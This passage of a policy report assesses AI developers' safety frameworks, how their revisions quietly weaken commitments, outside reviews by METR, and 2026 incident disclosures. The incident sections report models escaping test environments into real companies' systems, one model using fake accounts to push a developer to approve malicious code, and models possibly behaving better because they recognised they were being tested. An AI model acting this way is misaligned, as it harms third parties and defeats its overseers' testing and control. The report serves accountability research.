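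The graders also agree that companies' risk thresholds are too vague. The Midas Project found this problem at every company it reviewed. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. The Index recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all make their thresholds measurable. This agreement is more convincing than the rankings because anyone can check whether a company's framework contains measurable thresholds.

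The graders' results sometimes conflict with companies' own accounts. In their first Hiroshima reports, companies described several layers of security, but few had adopted watermarks. In the White House scores, companies did best on content provenance and worst on securing model weights. The results differ partly because the two groups of companies were different, and many large developers of image models had joined an industry standard for labelling content. Also, a company can tell the OECD it has strong security without giving details, whereas the researchers grading the White House commitments wanted evidence.

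### Does silence mean inaction?

Saeri and his co-authors found that 68 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged at least one AI risk, while 71 described something they were doing to reduce AI risks. At least three companies had therefore reported taking precautions without acknowledging any of the risks on the list, so their silence about risk did not mean that they were doing nothing.

A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that the practice doesn't exist when the company would have no good reason to keep it private. A bug bounty is useless if nobody knows about it, so a company that does not advertise one for its AI systems almost certainly does not have one. The average of 34% for outside reporting of weaknesses is therefore fairly good evidence of what companies were doing. Silence about safety evaluations also counts against a company, because companies had promised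 the White House that they would publish them, and one that ran the tests but kept the results to itself still broke that promise.

Silence about weight security is still evidence, though much weaker. Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards the company uses. Stelling and colleagues therefore gave it 74% for security measures, while they gave xAI and Naver zero. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". It may have had good reasons for leaving out the details, but Amazon evidently didn't think that much secrecy was necessary.

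A company may also stay silent about a risk because it is hardly affected, or because its lawyers worry that any statement could be used in court. Outsiders usually cannot tell these cases from neglect.

### Do high scores reward disclosure over safety?

The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to all nine companies it graded, and the five that answered received the five highest grades. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, and xAI had other serious weaknesses, including little sign of a safety team. But answering also gives the expert graders more to reward, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

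Rewarding disclosure is reasonable up to a point, because outsiders cannot check a safeguard they have never heard of. But a high score does not prove that a company is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI lead every ranking, yet their agents escaped from test environments in summer 2026. A company can therefore have one of the best frameworks in the industry and still fail at something as basic as keeping a test contained. These incidents do not show that the two companies are more dangerous than those with lower scores, which may have had incidents that nobody disclosed.

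Low scores are more informative than high ones, because even a good framework is only a set of promises that someone still needs to check. A company that has published no framework has given outsiders no grounds to trust it, whatever it does in private.

Graders could reduce this problem by giving more credit for independent checks. On some of Stelling and colleagues' criteria, a company can already earn marks by having outside auditors verify what it does, even if its public promises are less firm. The EU's AI Office could go further by comparing what signers of the EU Code publish with the fuller documents they send it, but it does not publish grades.

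## Whether promises hold over time and under test

A scorecard covers what a company's documents promised when someone read them. Comparing later versions of the same policy shows whether the promise is still there, and events sometimes test whether the company keeps it.

### How companies revise their safety frameworks

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much companies disclose when they change their frontier safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version from the twelve developers that have published a framework. Seven had issued at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

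Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced every commitment, from the firmest ("we must") to the weakest ("we may"), into the newer text. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who carried it out, how firm it was, what the company would publish or what would happen after a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction.

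In revisions that came with an account of what had changed, companies did not specifically describe 64% of the 392 material changes. They did not mention 30% of the changes at all. For another 34%, they named only the general subject, for example by writing that procedural commitments had changed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so these figures exclude its 88 material changes. Counting those as undisclosed would raise the share not specifically described from 64% to 71% and the share not mentioned at all from 30% to 43%.

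In 75% of cases where companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly disclosed | Of which not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
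| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second (2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
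| xAI, four revisions (2025–26) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Companies failed to clearly disclose 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. The shares they did not mention at all were similar (33% and 30%), so companies usually did refer to the area they had weakened, but less precisely. Zhu does not infer intent, but thinks the pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling better than accidental omission, which should affect both kinds of change equally.

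The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, including that of Anthropic's own framework. Zhu settled disputes under Zhu's own rules, and no second person coded the texts independently. Coding by two other Claude models on a sample of fifty changes gave undisclosed shares of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The count also weights trivial and serious changes equally, so it cannot show how much weaker a framework became overall.

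Some changes did not come with a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file with a different text still labelled version 1.1. The new text omitted the words "match or" from its description of the models covered, so it no longer applied to models that only match the most advanced ones. The Seoul commitments, which Meta had signed, do cover such models.

### What companies wrote about their changes

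Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, is the revision that matters most for the Seoul commitments. Under the previous version, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities called for stronger security than it had in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only while it has a significant lead. Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that the whole industry would have to address the remaining risks together.

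Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments require. But the duty to halt in commitment IV has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, so Anthropic's new policy appears weaker than its Seoul promise. The company's account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long, yet Zhu found that it did not clearly disclose 58 of the 86 material changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new policy in October as necessary for flexibility.

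Two rivals had already made similar changes. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and stated this in its changelog. Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. All three companies refer to competitors in their policies, so competition is a likely cause of the changes.

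Microsoft gave a different reason for reducing how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework. It had promised to do so every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. The changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the reviews would be less frequent. The EU Code of Practice calls for an assessment at least once a year. The code and the law behind it probably did influence Microsoft's promise, but the company lowered its own standard to the legal minimum.

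Other accounts of policy changes were less candid. Google DeepMind's definition of one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had included an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It replaced the example with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the removal.

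The EU Code and California's SB 53 both require companies to explain revisions, but neither requires them to list every changed commitment. Zhu proposes such a list, which a marked-up copy of the old text would provide automatically. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu checked one of these copies in full and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear.

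### Outside assessment: METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers its models pose. The company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples withheld from the public version, which made Anthropic's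 monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their agreement is reassuring only for a short time, because each new model is likely to be more capable.

The review is relevant to Seoul commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, and to action 1 of the Hiroshima Code, which calls for independent external testing. Anthropic more than met commitment VIII. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it let METR publish the criticism without redactions. The review does less to satisfy action 1, because the METR researchers did not test any models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

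The review probably wasn't caused by either code. Anthropic's policy has called for regular risk reports since February 2026, and METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier one in March. Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The EU Code may have added some pressure, since its signers should use independent evaluators.

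On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The company could not veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Three weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low. METR also judged it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

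This second finding is relevant to Seoul commitment II, under which companies check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic may have missed a warning level it had set itself. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR had gained much better access, but the public had to take more of its conclusion on trust.

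Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in its Frontier Compliance Framework in June 2026 and again in July. Neither changelog entry, as Zhu reproduces them, makes clear whether the new wording is stricter. Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions of the framework, but it published a marked-up copy of the July revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Incident sharing: models that entered real systems

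On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, an incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported its findings and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own, as reported by CNN in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and The Indian Express in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

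| Disclosed in 2026 | By | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems | The public; METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests | The public and the affected organisations |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own test | The public |
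| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems during a test | The public |
| September | Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests | The public |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January 2026 | The public, the affected parties and METR |

Under action 4 of the Hiroshima Code, companies should share information about incidents with governments, other developers and researchers. All four companies at least partly met this action by making the incidents public. They did worse on action 1, which calls for testing in secure environments. In Anthropic's four cases, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

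Anthropic's first account was also incomplete and partly wrong. The company missed the January incident in its search and found it only in August, while collecting records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In July Anthropic had written that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that the targets were real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model had written about its own beliefs.

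Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who pointed out that Anthropic had also given Congress its first explanation, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and had later retreated from it. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's public correction went beyond the Code, which contains no expectation that companies will correct incident reports.

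The UK institute's incident differed because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in later tests. The improvement may be due to better training, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Two organisations with access to the evidence can interpret it differently, which is a good reason to share the evidence as well as the conclusion.

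The order of events suggests that the companies were responding to one another more than to any code. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, notes that Anthropic's search followed OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet for long, since another company was the victim. Meta provides the strongest evidence, because it confirmed its incident despite never having filed a Hiroshima report and having refused to sign the EU Code. Some incident-reporting laws were already in force, but they require reports to officials, not public announcements. They may have made secrecy riskier without being the main reason for disclosure.

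### Dealing openly with evaluators: the OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR after the Hugging Face break-in, which was a good example of outside scrutiny, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), and OpenAI replied the next day.

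ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. They feared that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

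The public evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI's conduct was consistent with the relevant provisions, Actions 1 and 4 of the Hiroshima Code and Seoul commitment VIII. Action 4 lets a company protect its intellectual property, so dismissing someone who leaked trade secrets would not conflict with the Code, but dismissing someone for answering an invited investigator frankly would defeat the purpose of inviting one. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by naming the rule it thinks each researcher broke and describing in general terms what they disclosed.

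Nobody has shown that a code or law influenced the dismissals, and OpenAI cites only its own policies. But the case exposes a gap in the codes. The EU Code protects outside evaluators from retaliation, but evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but it may not cover conversations with a private group such as METR. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with METR on Anthropic's own incidents expressly permits employees to share confidential information. A clause like that would make such disputes less likely.

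### Why the most open companies can look the worst

All these cases came to light because a company, an evaluator, an employee or a journalist disclosed something. A company that never searched its test records would have had no incidents to announce in summer 2026. The number of known incidents at a company is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is.

Zhu's figures have a similar bias. Anthropic accounts for 45% of the weakened, removed or moved commitments, partly because it had more commitments to begin with. Zhu traced about 70 in each of Anthropic's older texts, compared with at most 49 in any other company's. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have no weakened commitments in the study because each had issued only one labelled version, and companies that had never published a framework could not appear in it.

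Critics also drew much of their evidence against Anthropic from its own Risk Report. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. One heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* concerns an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Disclosing these failures does not excuse them, but a two-page summary that omitted them would have given critics much less evidence.

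Outside evaluators can correct this bias only if companies make testable claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk. Evaluators also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. METR faced this problem with Anthropic's report, and it would have even less to examine at a company that published no report.
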